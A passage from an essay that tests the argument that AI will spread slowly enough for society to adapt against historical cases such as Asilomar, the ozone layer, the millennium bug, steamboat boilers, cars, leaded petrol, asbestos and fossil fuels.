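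Berg answered that the scientists had overestimated the risks but had no data, so caution was sensible. He also recalled that most of his committee privately thought the experiments carried little or no risk, though none of them would say the risk was zero. If so, they expected the experiments to be harmless and were taking precautions against a small chance of something much worse. Grace finds no strong evidence of a close call, but also no strong argument for safety that scientists should have accepted in 1975.

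I think this supports the pause more than it supports everything that followed. The moratorium was short, covered few experiments and gave people time to think. The detailed rules became harder to justify over time, and Berg himself said that after a year or two most scientists probably considered them unnecessary.

It is also doubtful that the precautions would have worked well against a real danger. The Harvard geneticist George Church and his colleagues later tested weakened *E. coli* of the kind the guidelines relied on, and found that it could live on nutrients from wild *E. coli* that had burst. Grace adds that the value of a partial safeguard depends on the harm. If an organism would escape about once a month, precautions that halve the chance would halve the number of stomach aches it causes, but if an escape would end civilisation, the same precautions would delay that by about a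 month.

The organisers deliberately left military uses off the agenda. After the Soviet Union collapsed, it emerged that Soviet scientists had used recombinant DNA to engineer biological weapons. The alarm about laboratory accidents seems to have been false, but a broader warning about the technology would have been correct.

Scientists met at Asilomar again in 2025 to mark the fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 conference, and one of the organisers criticised a different omission. *Governance Frameworks for Biotechnologies Beyond Conventional Containment* faults the 1975 approach for treating containment as the same thing as safety. That idea is little help with engineered crops or microbes meant to clean up pollution, which people intend to release.

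### The ozone layer

The warning about the ozone layer was correct. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. CFCs are so stable that they reach the stratosphere intact. Sunlight there breaks them apart and frees chlorine, which destroys ozone. Each chlorine atom comes out of the reaction unchanged, so it can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

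The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported that a large hole was opening in the ozone layer over Antarctica each spring, and two years later governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to limit the chemicals. They later tightened it until it had largely stopped production. A 1997 study for the Canadian government estimated that the treaty would cost $235 billion worldwide up to 2060 and bring benefits of $459 billion to fisheries, farming and materials, without putting a money value on the cancers prevented.

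*What would have happened to the ozone layer* (Newman, Oman and colleagues, 2009) simulated a world in which production of ozone-destroying chemicals grew by 3 percent a year without regulation. Its computer model linked the atmosphere's chemistry, winds and radiation. The simulated world had lost 17 percent of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67 percent by 2065. The polar losses lasted all year. In the lower stratosphere over the tropics, ozone held steady until about 2053, then fell almost to zero within five years. By 2060, sunburn-causing ultraviolet light had more than doubled in the northern mid-latitudes in summer.

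The collapse over the tropics is especially relevant to the slow-transition argument. The chemicals built up gradually, but tropical ozone showed no sign of collapse for decades. In the model, rising air eventually cooled the tropics enough for the reactions that cause the Antarctic hole, so even a perfect record of tropical ozone up to 2050 would have been a poor guide to levels in 2060.

*It's official*, a scientist's commentary on the study, points out that the model leaves out the effect of the extra CFCs on sea temperatures, though CFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases. I think the model's assumption that people never react matters more. Production grows 3 percent a year, reaching ten times its 1987 level by 2065, even as sunburn becomes much more common. Real governments would probably have acted at some point, so the 67 percent loss is a better estimate of the damage from never acting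 than of the benefit of this particular treaty. A late response would still have allowed serious damage, because CFCs stay in the air for decades after production stops.

Even with these doubts, this is the clearest example of an averted danger among the four cases. Laboratory work and atmospheric measurements have confirmed the chemistry independently of the forecast. Some harm still occurred, because the Antarctic hole had formed before the treaty existed. Richard Stolarski, one of the modellers, told NASA Earth Observatory that he had not expected the treaty to work as well as it did.

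### The millennium bug

Many twentieth-century computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year to save memory. On 1 January 2000, such a program might take "00" to mean 1900, and then miscalculate interest, reject valid cards or treat new records as a century old. Programmers had known about the problem for decades. The Canadian computer consultant Peter de Jager alerted many managers to it with his 1993 magazine article "Doomsday 2000", and by the late 1990s some people were predicting power cuts and bank failures.

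Businesses and governments searched their software for code that handled dates, then repaired or replaced it. The research firm Gartner estimated that this would cost between $300 billion and $600 billion worldwide, and the US Commerce Department put the American share at about $100 billion. The totals are rough, partly because many organisations replaced old systems that they would soon have replaced anyway.

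Very little went wrong. In Britain, thousands of card machines in shops stopped working a few days before the new year, because they checked dates several days ahead. A hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. The hospital error did serious harm, but neither fault spread.

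The Australian economist John Quiggin argued in *The Y2K Scare* (2005) that much of the spending was unnecessary. Countries such as Italy, Russia and South Korea did far less than the United States, Britain or Australia, and they fared about as well. So did many small businesses and American schools that had not finished their repairs. Many programs, such as those for budgets and loans, had also begun handling dates in 2000 well before the new year, with few serious failures. Quiggin thought that waiting and fixing whatever broke would have been cheaper for most systems.

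Defenders of the effort reply that the countries that prepared less also relied less on computers, especially old custom-built ones. Those countries could also benefit from repairs made elsewhere, since customers in Italy got the repaired version when an American company fixed a widely used program. Late starters could learn from published lists of faults. The British software engineer Martyn Thomas, who worked on the problem for the consultants Deloitte, has argued that the danger was real and that the repairs prevented it.

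The replies weaken Quiggin's comparison more for some kinds of system than for others. American schools used many of the same products as other American organisations, so a lack of computers does not explain why they had so little trouble, though they may have benefited from the manufacturers' repairs. A large bank that ran its own forty-year-old code had nobody else to repair it, so we can learn little from schools about what would have happened at such a bank. Quiggin gives strong evidence that many organisations overspent on routine systems, but much weaker evidence that banks, telephone companies and power grids could have waited.

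The millennium bug therefore seems to have been a real danger in some systems, which people fixed in time, and a false alarm in others. It was unusually easy to prepare for, because everyone knew the date and engineers could set a computer's clock forward to see what broke.

### Judging prevention by its result

A precaution that works prevents the disaster that would have been the most direct evidence it was needed. Suppose someone thinks a danger is equally likely to be real or imaginary. If a precaution is certain to stop a real danger, no disaster will happen either way, so the lack of one should not change that person's mind. If the precaution would stop a real danger only half the time, avoiding disaster is twice as likely when the danger is imaginary, so when no disaster happens, the chance that the danger was real falls from one in two to one in three.

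When no harm follows a precaution, that is better evidence of safety if the precaution was weak. The bacteria that biologists used after Asilomar were hardier than people believed, and the rules loosened as more laboratories did the experiments. If ordinary recombinant organisms had been very dangerous, some outbreak should have followed. None did, which is good evidence that they weren't, though people may have had no way to know this in 1974.

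Another way to recover some of the missing evidence is to compare people who took the precaution with people who didn't, as Quiggin did. This works best when the groups are otherwise alike and the precaution protects only those who take it, and the millennium bug met neither condition fully. A danger to the whole planet leaves no comparison group, because all countries share one atmosphere.

When people act on a warning early, they have to rely on models to estimate what would have happened otherwise. A model is most convincing when scientists can test its parts separately, as they did with the reactions that destroy ozone and the fusion of nitrogen. Its forecast of what people would have done is usually harder to test. Economists can accept the same ozone chemistry but disagree about the value of the Montreal Protocol because they differ on how soon governments would have acted without it.

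Near misses and small failures also show what a danger looks like when a precaution fails or comes too late. The Antarctic hole was direct evidence that chlorine could destroy ozone on a large scale. The Sheffield error showed that a wrong date could hurt people. But the software failures that repairs missed are not a fair sample of those they prevented, because engineers usually fixed the most important systems first. Estimating what the repairs prevented would require records of the faults engineers found in testing and what each would have done in use. Many organisations had little reason to keep such records after the date passed.

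The NIH also loosened its rules a little at a time and watched for harm, which let it correct some of its early overestimate of the risk. This method is reasonable only if the first sign of trouble is likely to be small and people can restore the rules in time. Testing the need for the Montreal Protocol this way would have been risky, because any CFCs released during the test would have stayed in the atmosphere for decades.

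## How have societies adapted to technologies that spread slowly?

The slow-transition argument relies mostly on absorbed dangers, where people learned from harm that had already happened. A technology hurts someone, people notice and trace the injury to its cause, and somebody finds a remedy. The remedy then has to reach everyone who uses the technology. A law can require it, courts can make those who leave it out pay for the resulting injuries, and insurers can charge them more. Manufacturers can also build it into the product, so that users get it without having to ask.

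People keep getting hurt while a society looks for the cause of the harm and a remedy. If a technology spreads slowly, fewer people use it before the remedy is ready, but slow spread does not guarantee that anyone will find the cause or adopt the remedy.

### Steamboat boilers

In the early nineteenth century, steamboats carried a fast-growing number of passengers on the Mississippi and the other western rivers of the United States. Their boilers sometimes burst. When the *Helen McGregor* blew up near Memphis in 1830, about 60 people died.

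Everyone could see the harm from boiler explosions, but few people understood the cause. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) describes engineers who had served apprenticeships as short as three months. According to one popular theory, water in the boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen, and the hydrogen exploded. After the 1830 disaster, the US Treasury paid the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, to investigate. Its researchers spent five years on experiments, which included blowing up boilers in a quarry. They showed that the water did not split and that a boiler could burst without a sudden rise in pressure.

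Many boiler explosions began with low water. The pumps that fed the boilers ran off the main drive shaft, so they stopped whenever the boat stopped, while the crew kept the fires burning to save time. As the water fell, the fire heated and weakened the exposed metal, so most boilers burst at or near a dock. Crews knew from experience that low water was dangerous, but not why. The remedy was a separate pump, called the "doctor", that kept working while the boat was docked. It came into wide use only shortly before 1852. The Franklin Institute's findings also spread slowly. The Institute printed 500 copies of its report, and most people on the rivers did not hear of it until 1849, when the Commissioner of Patents printed long extracts in a report with a run of 10,000.

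The first steamboat safety laws did little. Alabama required inspections in 1826 and other states followed, but Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* explains that these laws covered only travel within each state. In April 1838 the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed 151 people, and Congress soon passed the first federal safety regulation. It required inspectors to examine boilers twice a year but gave them no standard to apply. Their only pay was a $5 fee from the owner for each inspection, and many inspections were careless or fraudulent. The act also made an explosion evidence of negligence in court, but few victims sued, partly because many owners could not have paid damages.

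In 1852 Congress tried again. The government now paid the inspectors, who had to test every boiler once a year by filling it with water at one and a half times its working pressure. They also licensed engineers and pilots. Each boat needed safety valves, one of them in a locked case so the crew could not tamper with it.

The yearly figures that Langlois and colleagues use give these totals for the western rivers:

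| Years | Explosions | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1825–29 | 17 | 38 | 88 |
| 1833–37 | 45 | 23 | 437 |
| 1839–43 | 39 | 10 | 316 |
| 1847–51 | 68 | 9 | 817 |
| 1853–57 | 29 | 2 | 232 |

Craftsmen were making travel safer long before any effective law, through many small improvements to engines and boilers. But traffic grew faster than safety improved, so explosions killed about nine times as many people in 1847–51 as in the late 1820s.

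Explosions per mile roughly halved around the time of the 1838 act, but Langlois and colleagues found that this was no more than the existing trend would predict. But they estimated that the 1852 act cut explosions per mile by about 65 percent, after allowing for the trend, the age of the boats and how crowded they were. They projected that without the act, the rate in 1860 would still have been higher than the actual rate in 1853.

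The doctor pump and better water gauges arrived at about the same time as the act, so they may have contributed to the drop. To check, the three economists looked for a similar drop beginning in 1848 or 1850 and found none. The law is therefore the more likely cause, though eight years of data are not enough to be certain. The Treasury also introduced one safety device that turned out to be a failure, and Bernhardt (2008), in *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion*, describes how steamboat engineers resisted it.

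### Cars

In the five years before the 1852 act, steamboat boiler explosions killed about 10 people per 100 million person-miles. American roads were about as deadly in 1940, with 11 deaths per 100 million vehicle-miles. The comparison is rough, since a car may carry several people and the steamboat figure leaves out fires and sinkings.

The long-term record of traffic deaths comes from the Federal Highway Administration's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2025). Data for the latest full year come from the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026).

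| Year | Deaths on US roads | Deaths per 100 million vehicle-miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1921 | 13,253 | 24.1 |
| 1940 | 32,914 | 10.9 |
| 1966 | 50,894 | 5.5 |
| 1972 | 55,600 | 4.4 |
| 2000 | 41,945 | 1.5 |
| 2025 | 36,640 | 1.1 |

Congress first regulated the safety of car design in 1966. By then the death rate per mile had fallen by 77 percent from its 1921 level. It has since fallen by another 80 percent, but over a longer period, so the yearly decline was slightly faster before the law than after it.

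The law may still have helped. The death rate had stopped falling by the early 1960s and was rising again when Congress acted. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the regulator that grew out of the 1966 laws, estimates in *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* that its standards prevented more than 860,000 deaths between 1968 and 2019. It puts their cost at about $1 trillion and their benefits at $17.3 trillion. However, the agency has an interest in showing that its standards work, and manufacturers might have fitted some of the equipment anyway.

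An earlier NHTSA study, summarised in Global NCAP's *Vehicle Safety Technology Has Saved Over 600,000 Lives Since 1960 Says NHTSA*, credited seat belts with more than 330,000 of the 613,501 lives that vehicle technology saved between 1960 and 2012. Air bags, better brakes and electronic stability control, which helps to prevent skids, also saved many lives. NHTSA estimates that safer cars reduced the risk of death for someone in an average car by 56 percent between the late 1950s and 2012. Deaths per mile fell by 77 percent between 1960 and 2012, so other changes must have contributed too.

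Many of these remedies came long after people had noticed the harm. *A Moment in Time* (Weingroff, 2021), a history published by the highway agency, traces the delay in car safety to a dispute about what caused crashes. Safety campaigns concentrated on roads and drivers, and blamed crashes on "the nut behind the wheel". In 1956 Ford advertised a car with safety features, but it sold badly, and the industry stopped using safety as a selling point. The lawyer Ralph Nader argued that drivers would always make mistakes, and that cars should protect people when they did. His 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed* criticised General Motors in particular, and the company had him investigated to try to discredit him. When this came out, the Senate questioned the company's president on live television. A few months later the House of Representatives passed the final car safety bill by 365 votes to none.

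President Lyndon Johnson said in his *Remarks at the Signing of the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act* that more than 1.5 million Americans had died on the roads since 1900. The Federal Highway Administration's yearly figures total 1.49 million by the end of 1965. About 390,000 of those people died in the ten years that began with Ford's failed campaign. Manufacturers already knew how to build safer cars, which would have saved some, but not all, of them. Deaths kept rising until 1972, partly because the standards applied only to new vehicles and most people were still driving old ones.

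*Motor-Vehicle Safety*, an article by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, counts the improvement in road safety among the great public health achievements of the twentieth century. Americans have also largely accepted the danger that remains, since tens of thousands of them still die on the roads each year and few people propose giving up cars.

### Electric factories

Electrification is the standard example of slow diffusion. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000) summarises the economic historian Paul David's research on why American factories took so long to benefit from electric power. Thomas Edison introduced central power stations in 1881. Electric motors provided less than half of one percent of the mechanical power in American manufacturing at the end of that decade, about 5 percent in 1899, and more than 50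 percent only in the 1920s.

In older factories, one large steam engine or waterwheel turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the motion down to each machine. Early adopters of electric power gained little because many simply replaced the engine with a big electric motor and kept the shafts. The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor. Buteau explains in *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats* that a factory without shafts could be a lighter, single-storey building, and managers could arrange the machines in the order of the work.

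Reorganizing factories around electric motors required new buildings. Narayanan and Kapoor note in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that firms also had to find new ways to control production through trial and error. Workers got more freedom in how they did their jobs, so firms had to change whom they hired and how they trained them. Better motors encouraged more factories to convert, and more conversions encouraged further improvements, so neither could advance far without the other. David found that the spread of motors on individual machines was closely associated with a surge in manufacturing productivity between 1919 and 1929, about forty years after Edison's first power stations.

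David's work on electricity is good evidence that a powerful technology can take decades to change an economy. It is weaker evidence about safety, because David measured how long people waited for electricity's benefits, not how they dealt with its dangers.

Writing about the slow transition to computers, David argued that no automatic market mechanism guaranteed the gains and that governments would be foolish simply to wait for them.

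### Wages in the Industrial Revolution

Adaptation can take longer than a working life. *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009) reports that output per worker in Britain rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages, meaning what workers' pay could buy, rose by only 12 percent. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90 percent and real wages by 123 percent. Allen named the earlier period after Friedrich Engels, who wrote in 1845 about the misery of English workers.

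Allen explains both periods with a model of investment. New machines made capital more valuable, so the rate of profit rose from about 10 percent in the late eighteenth century to more than 20 percent in the middle of the nineteenth. Owners saved and invested much of their profits. Once there was enough capital to make full use of the new technology, wages began to rise along with output. Other historians put more weight on bad harvests, the Napoleonic Wars and the Corn Laws, which kept food expensive until 1846.

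The figures are also disputed. In *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, Crafts (2020) used Allen's own method to recalculate the growth in output per worker and got 39 percent. He also points out that Allen's preferred price index gives wage growth of 18 percent. Two other research teams estimate that wages grew by 35 and 46.5 percent. The higher estimate would mean that wages kept up with output per worker, though Crafts sees no good reason to prefer their data.

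Crafts also rejects Allen's claim that labour's share of national income fell substantially. The prices of British products, such as cotton cloth for export, fell faster than workers' cost of living, so wages could keep up with the value of what workers made while buying little more than before. Crafts estimates that the share going to profits grew mainly at the expense of landowners. He adds that in earlier centuries, such fast population growth would have cut real wages by about a quarter.

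Allen and Crafts still agree that living standards improved very slowly for decades. Someone who started work at 20 in 1780 would have been 80 when Allen's pause ended. The higher wages went to later workers and could not compensate those who had worked before them.

Noticing a harm, tracing its cause and fixing it hardly worked here. No single event caused low wages the way a burst boiler causes a death, and leading economists of the time disagreed about the cause. Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo blamed population growth, while Karl Marx blamed labour-saving machines. If Allen's model is right, wages eventually rose because investment caught up with technology, not because anyone found the right remedy.

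### Conditions for adaptation

Boilers and cars were easier to make safe for several reasons, one of which is that their harm was visible. Visibility can matter more than the size of the harm, because a single disaster shocks people more than a larger number of deaths that happen one at a time. The historian Louis Hunter estimated that steamboat explosions killed about 3,300 Americans between 1816 and 1848. Congress had passed one safety law by then and passed a much stronger one in 1852. It did not regulate the safety of cars until they had killed more than four hundred times as many people. Visibility is only part of the explanation, because Americans had also grown used to driving and blamed crashes on drivers.

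The harm was also local. An explosion destroyed one boat and harmed the people on board, but other boats kept running while people worked out what had gone wrong. Learning this way requires many separate accidents, none so large that people can't continue learning.

People also have to connect the harm to its cause. With boilers, this took experiments. Engineers knew fairly early how to protect people in a car crash, but for years the industry and many safety groups blamed drivers, which made redesign seem unnecessary. When the cause acts slowly or far away, people may not find it until the damage is widespread.

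To adapt, a society also has to survive with its institutions still able to act. Boiler explosions and car crashes never threatened Congress, the courts or the press. General Motors was one of the most powerful companies in the country, yet senators could summon its president and reporters could write about the detectives it hired. An institution also needs authority over the whole problem, which individual states lacked when steamboats travelled between them.

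None of these conditions follows from slow diffusion. A technology can spread over fifty years and still do harm that is hard to see or trace, and it can weaken the institutions that would have to respond. The sceptic therefore needs to show both that AI will spread slowly and that its most serious harms would be like a burst boiler in these respects. Four cases cannot prove that every condition is essential, but the slow and disputed recovery of wages suggests that adapting is much harder when the cause is unclear.

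### Getting used to losses

Another objection is that people who grew up with a technology are poor judges of whether society adapted to it. A reader commenting on an article in Transformer, a publication about AI, calls this the "Ad Normalis fallacy". The reader argues that we accept an old invention because it is normal to us, not because humanity considered it and decided it was a good idea.

The blogger algon33 argues that many of the people who warned about new technologies were right. Books did weaken the habit of memorising long poems, coffee houses did help revolutionaries organise, and machines did put textile workers out of work. The warnings look foolish now because most of us no longer value what was lost. The blogger still thinks these changes were worth it overall, and admits that many warnings were vague or exaggerated. Some of the examples are doubtful. For instance, the post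 gives no evidence for its claim that television destroyed people's ability to read complex works.

The objection does little to weaken the claim that boilers became safer. The number of explosions does not depend on how people's values have changed since 1830, and steamboat passengers then, like passengers today, did not want to die in an explosion.

It has more force with cars, because the result depends on what one measures. Between 1937 and 2023, deaths per mile on American roads fell by 91 percent. According to the National Safety Council's *Car Crash Deaths and Rates*, deaths per head of population fell by only 56 percent over the same period, from 30.8 to 13.4 per 100,000. The fall per head is smaller because Americans now drive much more. Someone who values the extra travel will prefer the figure per mile, but someone who remembered life before cars might be less impressed, thinking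 that much of the driving had become necessary only because everyone else drove. Neither figure includes losses such as children's freedom to roam alone, which algon33 mentions.

Engels described the workers' condition while it was happening, and economists can still roughly measure what happened to their wages almost two centuries later because people kept records of pay and prices. Nobody kept similar records of what losing a craft meant to a skilled textile worker, and the average wage can rise even if that worker never recovers.

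Historians can reduce the problem by using writing from the time to judge a change by the standards of the people who lived through it. This works best for harms those people could already recognise, such as death and poverty. It works less well for a slow change in what people want, because those who would have objected most are no longer alive.

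## When has slow spread let harm build up?

Steamboat boilers and cars injured people suddenly and in plain view. Some other technologies spread just as slowly, but their harm built up for decades before governments did much about it, even though someone had recognised the danger early on. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) helps explain why correct early warnings aren't acted on in time. Its case histories include mercury poisoning around Minamata Bay in Japan and a pesticide that made many of the men who used it sterile.

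### Leaded petrol

In 1921 Thomas Midgley and his colleagues at General Motors found that a few grams of tetraethyl lead in a gallon of petrol stopped engine "knock", which happens when fuel ignites too early. Engines could then run at higher compression and produce more power. In 1924 Standard Oil, General Motors and General Motors' part-owner DuPont formed a company to sell the additive. They named it the Ethyl Corporation and kept the word "lead" out of the advertising.

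People had known since Roman times that lead was poisonous. *Ethyl* (Kovarik, 2005) lists scientists from MIT, Harvard and Yale who warned General Motors privately. In 1922, the US Public Health Service asked about the danger to the public. Midgley replied that the company had given the question "very serious consideration", although it had no experimental data.

In October 1924 five workers at Standard Oil's refinery in Bayway, New Jersey, died within days of one another, after hallucinations and fits of violence. Men had also died at two other plants. Needleman and Gee put the total at about a dozen deaths in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, while Kovarik puts it at nineteen or more. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned sales of leaded petrol.

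These deaths showed that the concentrated additive could kill, but not whether car exhaust would harm the public. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, told newspapers that a faulty car on Fifth Avenue might cause poisoning and mania among people on the street, which proved exaggerated. But he correctly predicted, in an April 1925 speech quoted in *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*, that "conditions will grow worse so gradually" that leaded petrol would be "in nearly universal use before the public and the government awakens".

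The Public Health Service held a hearing in Washington on 20 May 1925. Its head had planned to spend two or three days on alternatives to lead, but the hearing ended in less than seven hours. Industry speakers said that lead was essential to progress, that no one had shown any risk to the public, and that it had no substitute. Yet in 1921 Midgley had driven a car on petrol mixed with 30 percent alcohol and praised the results. Alcohol was expensive, while a penny's worth of lead treated a gallon, and Midgley had calculated that leaded petrol could earn about $36 million a year.

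Much of the argument was about the burden of proof. David Edsall, the dean of Harvard Medical School, said that the hazard was clear and that only long and careful study could justify continuing. Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official, replied that 27 months of public use should have revealed any poisonings, and none had appeared. Few people knew that he was a paid consultant to Ethyl. His reasoning would have been sound for a fast-acting poison, but lead accumulates in the body, so two years without visible illness was weak evidence of safety.

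Ethyl stopped sales while a government committee investigated. The committee examined 252 drivers, garage attendants and factory workers over seven months and found "no good grounds" for a ban. It also warned that longer exposure might cause chronic disease and urged the government to keep studying the question, but the Public Health Service never did.

For the next forty years, Ethyl and General Motors paid for all the research on the additive. The leading authority, Robert Kehoe, ran a Cincinnati laboratory that the industry had founded. Kehoe compared workers who handled the additive with others in the same plant, found lead in both groups, and concluded that some lead in the body was natural and harmless. When critics objected that the second group had been breathing the same air, he tested farmers in a remote Mexican village and found lead in them too. In 1936 the US Federal Trade Commission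 ordered Ethyl's competitors to stop calling leaded petrol dangerous.

The geochemist Clair Patterson, an outsider, exposed the mistake. He was measuring the age of the Earth when he found that lead contaminated his samples. He traced the contamination in Greenland ice, deep-sea fish and ancient mummies, and concluded that modern people carried about 600 times as much lead as pre-industrial people. Kehoe's Mexican farmers had been exposed like everyone else, so comparing them with factory workers could not show what lead did to people. After Patterson published this in 1965, representatives of Ethyl offered him research money. He turned it down, and the Public Health Service later declined to renew his contract.

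In 1979 Herbert Needleman reported that children with more lead in their milk teeth scored about five points lower on intelligence tests, on average. Nobody can detect a loss that small in a single child, but if scores have their usual spread around the average, a five-point drop across a whole population raises the share of children below 70 from 2.3 to 4.8 percent and cuts the share above 130 from 2.3 to 1.0 percent.

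The United States began to remove lead from petrol before most of this evidence existed. *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* reports that when the US Environmental Protection Agency first proposed limits in 1972, its staff had trouble finding scientists who would publicly support the limits. Ethyl and DuPont sued, and a court threw out the final rule, but an appeal court restored it in 1976, holding that regulation under the Clean Air Act "should precede, and hopefully prevent, the perceived harm". By then General Motors also wanted unleaded petrol, because lead ruined the catalytic converters the company was fitting to its cars to meet new pollution limits.

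Germany cut the lead in its petrol in 1972 and again in 1976. The American phase-out took until 1995. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021, almost a century after the Washington hearing. Some propeller aircraft still use leaded fuel.

*Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* (Chen, Gazze and colleagues, 2025) estimates that leaded petrol released more than nine million tonnes of lead. It concludes that in the 1970s and 1980s at least half the world's people had enough lead in their blood to trigger action today. That conclusion depends on today's stricter standards. In the 1960s, American officials worried about a child only above 60 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, and the threshold is now 3.5. The average American child had 13.7 micrograms per decilitre in 1976 and 2.0 in 2000.

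According to Type Investigations (2000), an American investigative newsroom, a 1985 EPA study estimated that lead-related heart disease had killed up to 5,000 Americans a year before the phase-out of leaded petrol. Needleman and Gee cite an estimate that the fall in blood lead raised average IQ by five or six points, worth $100 billion to $300 billion for each year's newborns. The dollar figure depends on how one values IQ, and part of the gain came from manufacturers removing lead from food cans and house paint in the same years.

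### Asbestos

The first official warning about asbestos, a fireproof mineral fibre, came even earlier. In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, reported that its dust was injuring workers and that under a microscope the particles looked sharp and jagged, like glass. In 1906 a London doctor, Montague Murray, told a government committee about a patient who had died with scarred lungs. The man had said he was the last survivor of ten people from his workroom. Murray thought factories had since become less dusty and the disease would become rarer.

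Britain did not regulate asbestos dust until 1931, after a government survey found scarred lungs in about a quarter of 363 asbestos workers. The rules covered dusty factory processes but not the builders and shipyard workers who later handled the finished products. Researchers linked asbestos to lung cancer in the 1950s and to mesothelioma in 1960. Mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs and abdomen, usually appears twenty to fifty years after exposure. Needleman and Gee report that early studies of asbestos workers used less familiar words such as "malignancy" instead of "cancer" at the request of manufacturers.

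Such a long delay makes it hard to learn from experience. Suppose that use of a material doubles every ten years and causes a fatal disease thirty years after exposure. By the time doctors see the first deaths, people are using eight times as much of the material as when those victims were exposed. Seven-eighths of all exposure has happened within the last thirty years, so most of the people who will die from it are not yet ill. Even if the government bans the material that day, yearly deaths will keep rising for thirty years.

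The delay also makes it easy to believe that conditions have improved, as Murray sincerely did. People who fall ill now worked in the factory thirty years ago, so the owner can always say that it is safer today, and no one can check that claim until today's workers have grown old.

British deaths from mesothelioma followed the same pattern, rising from about 150 in 1968 to around 2,500 a year in the 2010s. Asbestos imports peaked in the 1960s and early 1970s, and Britain banned the last type in 1999. The European Union completed its ban in 2005. The United States did not issue a ban on the last type still in use there until 2024.

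### Fossil fuels

When people started to burn coal on a large scale, nobody could have given a useful warning about its effect on the climate. In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the Earth by five or six degrees Celsius. At the rate people were then burning coal, he expected a large rise in carbon dioxide to take thousands of years, and he thought a warmer climate would be welcome. Carbon dioxide in the air has already risen by about half since pre-industrial times.

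Arrhenius badly underestimated how much coal, oil and gas people would burn. Yearly carbon dioxide emissions from these fuels grew from about 2 billion tonnes in 1900 to 23 billion in 1990. That growth of less than 3 percent a year is hard to notice, but it doubles emissions about every 26 years. When something doubles at regular intervals, each interval adds about as much as all the earlier ones together. Most of the harm therefore comes late, after people have come to depend on its source.

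Unruh's *Understanding Carbon Lock-in* describes this dependence as a combination of technologies, companies and government institutions that keep one another in place. Cars, for instance, led people to build roads, filling stations and distant suburbs, where life without a car is difficult. Car makers, oil companies and governments that taxed fuel then had money and jobs at stake. Some writers fear that people could come to depend on AI in a similar way and gradually lose influence over society.

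US President Lyndon Johnson's science advisers warned in 1965 that carbon dioxide might noticeably change the climate by 2000. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, the issue reached the political agenda two to three decades after scientists confirmed that the effect could be large. Its author attributes most of the supposed scientific controversy since then to interests that opposed controls. Governments signed a climate treaty in 1992, yet more than half of all carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have occurred since 1990.

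Even if people in 1900 had fully understood the harm from burning coal, they might reasonably have chosen to burn it, because they had no easy other way to get heat, transport and industry. Knowing earlier would have helped most by giving them a reason to develop alternatives before so much else depended on fossil fuels.

### Collingridge's dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge described a general form of this problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they do not know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time they know enough, control has become "costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). His example was the car, which would have been easy to redesign in 1908, but no one could have foreseen its effects on the air or daily life.

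Collingridge thought better forecasts could not solve the dilemma, and he wanted people to make decisions that were easy to correct. By his definition, quoted in Croy (1996), *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, a decision is easy to correct when people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and the mistake does little damage that they cannot soon undo. In practice this favours many small installations over a few huge ones, and equipment that costs little to abandon. It also means keeping alternatives in use and continuing to monitor a technology after it has become established.

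He also wanted to make experts less dogmatic. He called the domination of a field by a few experts the "Kehoe problem", after the scientist who defended leaded petrol. Applying his advice in 1925 might have meant selling alcohol blends alongside leaded petrol and paying for independent research on both.

Collingridge accepted that this flexibility costs money. Croy argues that deciding how much to spend on it requires some idea of how likely and how serious mistakes will be, which is the kind of prediction Collingridge ruled out. Croy recommends developing some technologies that are easy to correct, without requiring that all of them be. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, add that Collingridge never says precisely what he means by "early" and "late".

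The UCLA article makes the more optimistic objection that industrial countries have managed many risks well since the 1970s, partly because new technologies often do harm in familiar ways. For example, a new engine still emits pollutants that chemists understand. Regulation usually comes late but often catches up. The author counts this as success only if nature is "sufficiently forgiving", meaning that no sudden collapse or irreversible change happens before regulation catches up.

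Leaded petrol fits neither account well. Regulation took half a century, but ignorance was not the main obstacle, because scientists knew in 1925 that lead was a poison and Henderson predicted what would happen. The dilemma describes fossil fuels much better.

### Why more time did not help

People had decades to respond to the 1920s warnings about lead, the kind of time that gradual change is expected to provide under the slow-transition argument. They made little use of it, for reasons that also apply to asbestos and fossil fuels.

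Courts, newspapers and insurers respond to identifiable victims. The family of someone killed in a boiler explosion knew the cause, but parents could not know that their child had lost five points of IQ, or prove that leaded petrol was responsible. Asbestos victims could eventually be identified, but by then the factory might have closed.

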